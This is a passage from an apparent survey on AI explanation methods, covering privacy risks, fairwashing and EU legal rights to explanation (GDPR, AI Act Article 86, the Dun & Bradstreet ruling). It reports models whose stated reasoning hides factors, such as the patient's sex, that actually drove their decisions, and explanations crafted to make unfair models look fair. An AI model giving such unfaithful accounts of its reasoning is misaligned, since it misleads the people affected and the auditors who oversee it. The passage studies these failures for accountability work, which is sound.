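The study did not measure how much privacy the rewriting provided. DP-Prompt kept faithfulness fairly high, but its strictest setting was ε = 118 per token, which allows one original to be about 10^51 times as likely as another. This guarantees almost no privacy, although the paraphrases may still protect people in practice. The researchers suggest membership inference tests as a next step.

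Developers can add the noise during training instead of rewriting the text. Huang and colleagues found that this greatly weakened their attacks on image models while accuracy stayed high, but Dhaini and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which it severely damaged both accuracy and explanations. Neither result concerns text. A simpler precaution is to give each explanation only to the person it concerns and to limit repeated requests, since a membership attack requires explanations for other people's records.

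### Explanations that conceal bias

An explanation can also reveal too little, which may suit a company with an unfair model. In 2019, Aïvodji and others showed that someone can explain an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair, which they called fairwashing. Pruthi and others found in 2020 that attention weights can mislead in the same way, as in the model that seemed to ignore "he" and "she". Explanations can also hide bias without anyone intending it. In the medical experiments by Bürger and colleagues, models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the patient's sex, even when it had influenced the diagnosis.

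An auditor therefore cannot establish that a model is fair from explanations alone, and also needs to test how it behaves. Suppose she submits 100 loan applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and the model approves 60 of the men's versions and 45 of the women's. If every explanation mentions only income and debts, the explanations are wrong or incomplete, because income and debts were the same in both versions. She can run this test without knowing how the model works, but she needs access to the model that makes the real decisions, and she will find only the biases she thinks to test for.

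Evidence from inside the model could widen the search for hidden bias. Barez and colleagues describe how an automated agent might investigate a hidden gender bias. It would train a probe to detect gender in the model's activations, turn the probe into a steering vector, and check whether adding that vector to the activations changes the output. However, they report that tools for examining internals have not yet clearly improved such agents, which can also work by testing behaviour alone.

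### Publishing what researchers find

Knowledge of a model's internals can help people weaken its safeguards as well as build them. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers should weigh the possible harm before publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, and that sometimes they should not publish it. They also argue that researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model should first help the developer fix it.

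The same survey defends openness because published work lets outsiders check and repeat results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attackers and defenders, so the survey treats the risk as a reason to use interpretability research carefully, not to restrict it.

The two positions are compatible if restraint applies to the details of a particular deployed model and openness applies to methods and general findings. This distinction is hard to maintain, because anyone with a model's weights can use a good published method to work out the details. Delaying disclosure also achieves less for models with public weights, since a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. If a company keeps its analysis private, outsiders cannot check its claim that a safeguard works. Barez and colleagues recommend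 that developers test their systems against adversaries who fully know the safeguards, which would make safety depend less on secrecy.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

A rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation under two European Union laws: the GDPR, which protects personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
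|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with such effects, if the person considers the impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights adverse |
| What she can obtain | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and likely consequences of the processing | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
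| Who must provide it | The organisation that controls the data | The organisation that uses the system |

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

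Scholars have long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making (2025)* points out that the word "solely" also limits the GDPR's rule. The rule may not apply if a loan officer considers the model's output and makes the decision herself.

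The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled part of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her little except that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and claimed that any further detail was a trade secret. An Austrian court found that withholding this information breached the GDPR, but the city authority in Vienna refused to enforce the decision.

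The CJEU held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. A company can, for example, tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, disputes over trade secrets can go to private proceedings.

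Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision, as long as they base it on the system's output. It covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, but not those for critical infrastructure (point 2). The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

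The new right's start date is also uncertain. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

The European Commission's consolidated text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, marks no change to the article. The date it takes effect could still have changed, because Article 113 sets the dates. A delay to the duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems would not automatically delay Article 86, which is in the chapter on monitoring and remedies. However, the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and a company might argue that its system does not count as high-risk until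 the postponed rules apply.

### Whether an unfaithful or unstable explanation is enough

Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions mention faithfulness or stability, and neither law names a method such as SHAP. A company can meet part of Article 86, the duty to explain the system's role in a decision, without looking inside the model. For example, "The model rated your application as high risk, and our staff refuse all applications with that rating" describes the system's role quite well, but it leaves out why the rating was high, which is probably one of the main elements of the decision that the article also requires the company to explain.

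The case against unfaithful explanations is still strong. If a bank tells an applicant in a letter that she was rejected because of her debts, when the model rejected her for an employment gap, the letter does not describe the procedure "actually applied". It also undermines her right to contest the decision, because she will dispute the wrong reason. This is a small inference from the ruling, which concerned a scoring formula rather than a language model.

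The legal case against unstable explanations is weaker. No provision requires a bank to give the same reason each time it explains a decision. If the reason changes when the bank reruns the method on the same file, the bank will find it hard to show that the reason in its letter was a main element of the decision. But if either reason was enough for a refusal, a letter giving either one would be true, though incomplete.

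Some commentators go further than the texts:

- *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements (2026)* treats faithfulness and robustness as a "non-negotiable baseline" for the Act's explanation duties, including Article 86. SHAP is among the methods it rates highly, but such general ratings do not show that SHAP is stable on text, where repeated runs on film reviews often disagreed.
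- The consumer organisation BEUC argues in BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.
- *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law (2026)* uses credit scoring to argue that current explanation methods are inadequate for legal purposes. It proposes "justifiable AI" and a broad reading of the word "explanation".
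- *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World (2026)* proposes that companies state the limitations of an explanation alongside the explanation itself.

A broad reading is risky because any sound argument for a decision would count as an explanation, so a bank could have a second model write a persuasive defence of each refusal. Participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues found such after-the-fact arguments more helpful than the first model's own reasoning.

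A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by rerunning the model with lower debts, then with a shorter employment gap, and reporting which change would have reversed the refusal. This fits the Court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result, and it does not require the bank to rely on an attribution or an explanation generated by the model.

The applicant still has to trust that the bank ran the test honestly. In the Austrian case, an expert thought the woman could check her explanation only if she also received a list of scores for the six months before and after her own. Such a list could expose other customers' data, so a regulator or court that can examine the records in private is better placed to make the comparison.
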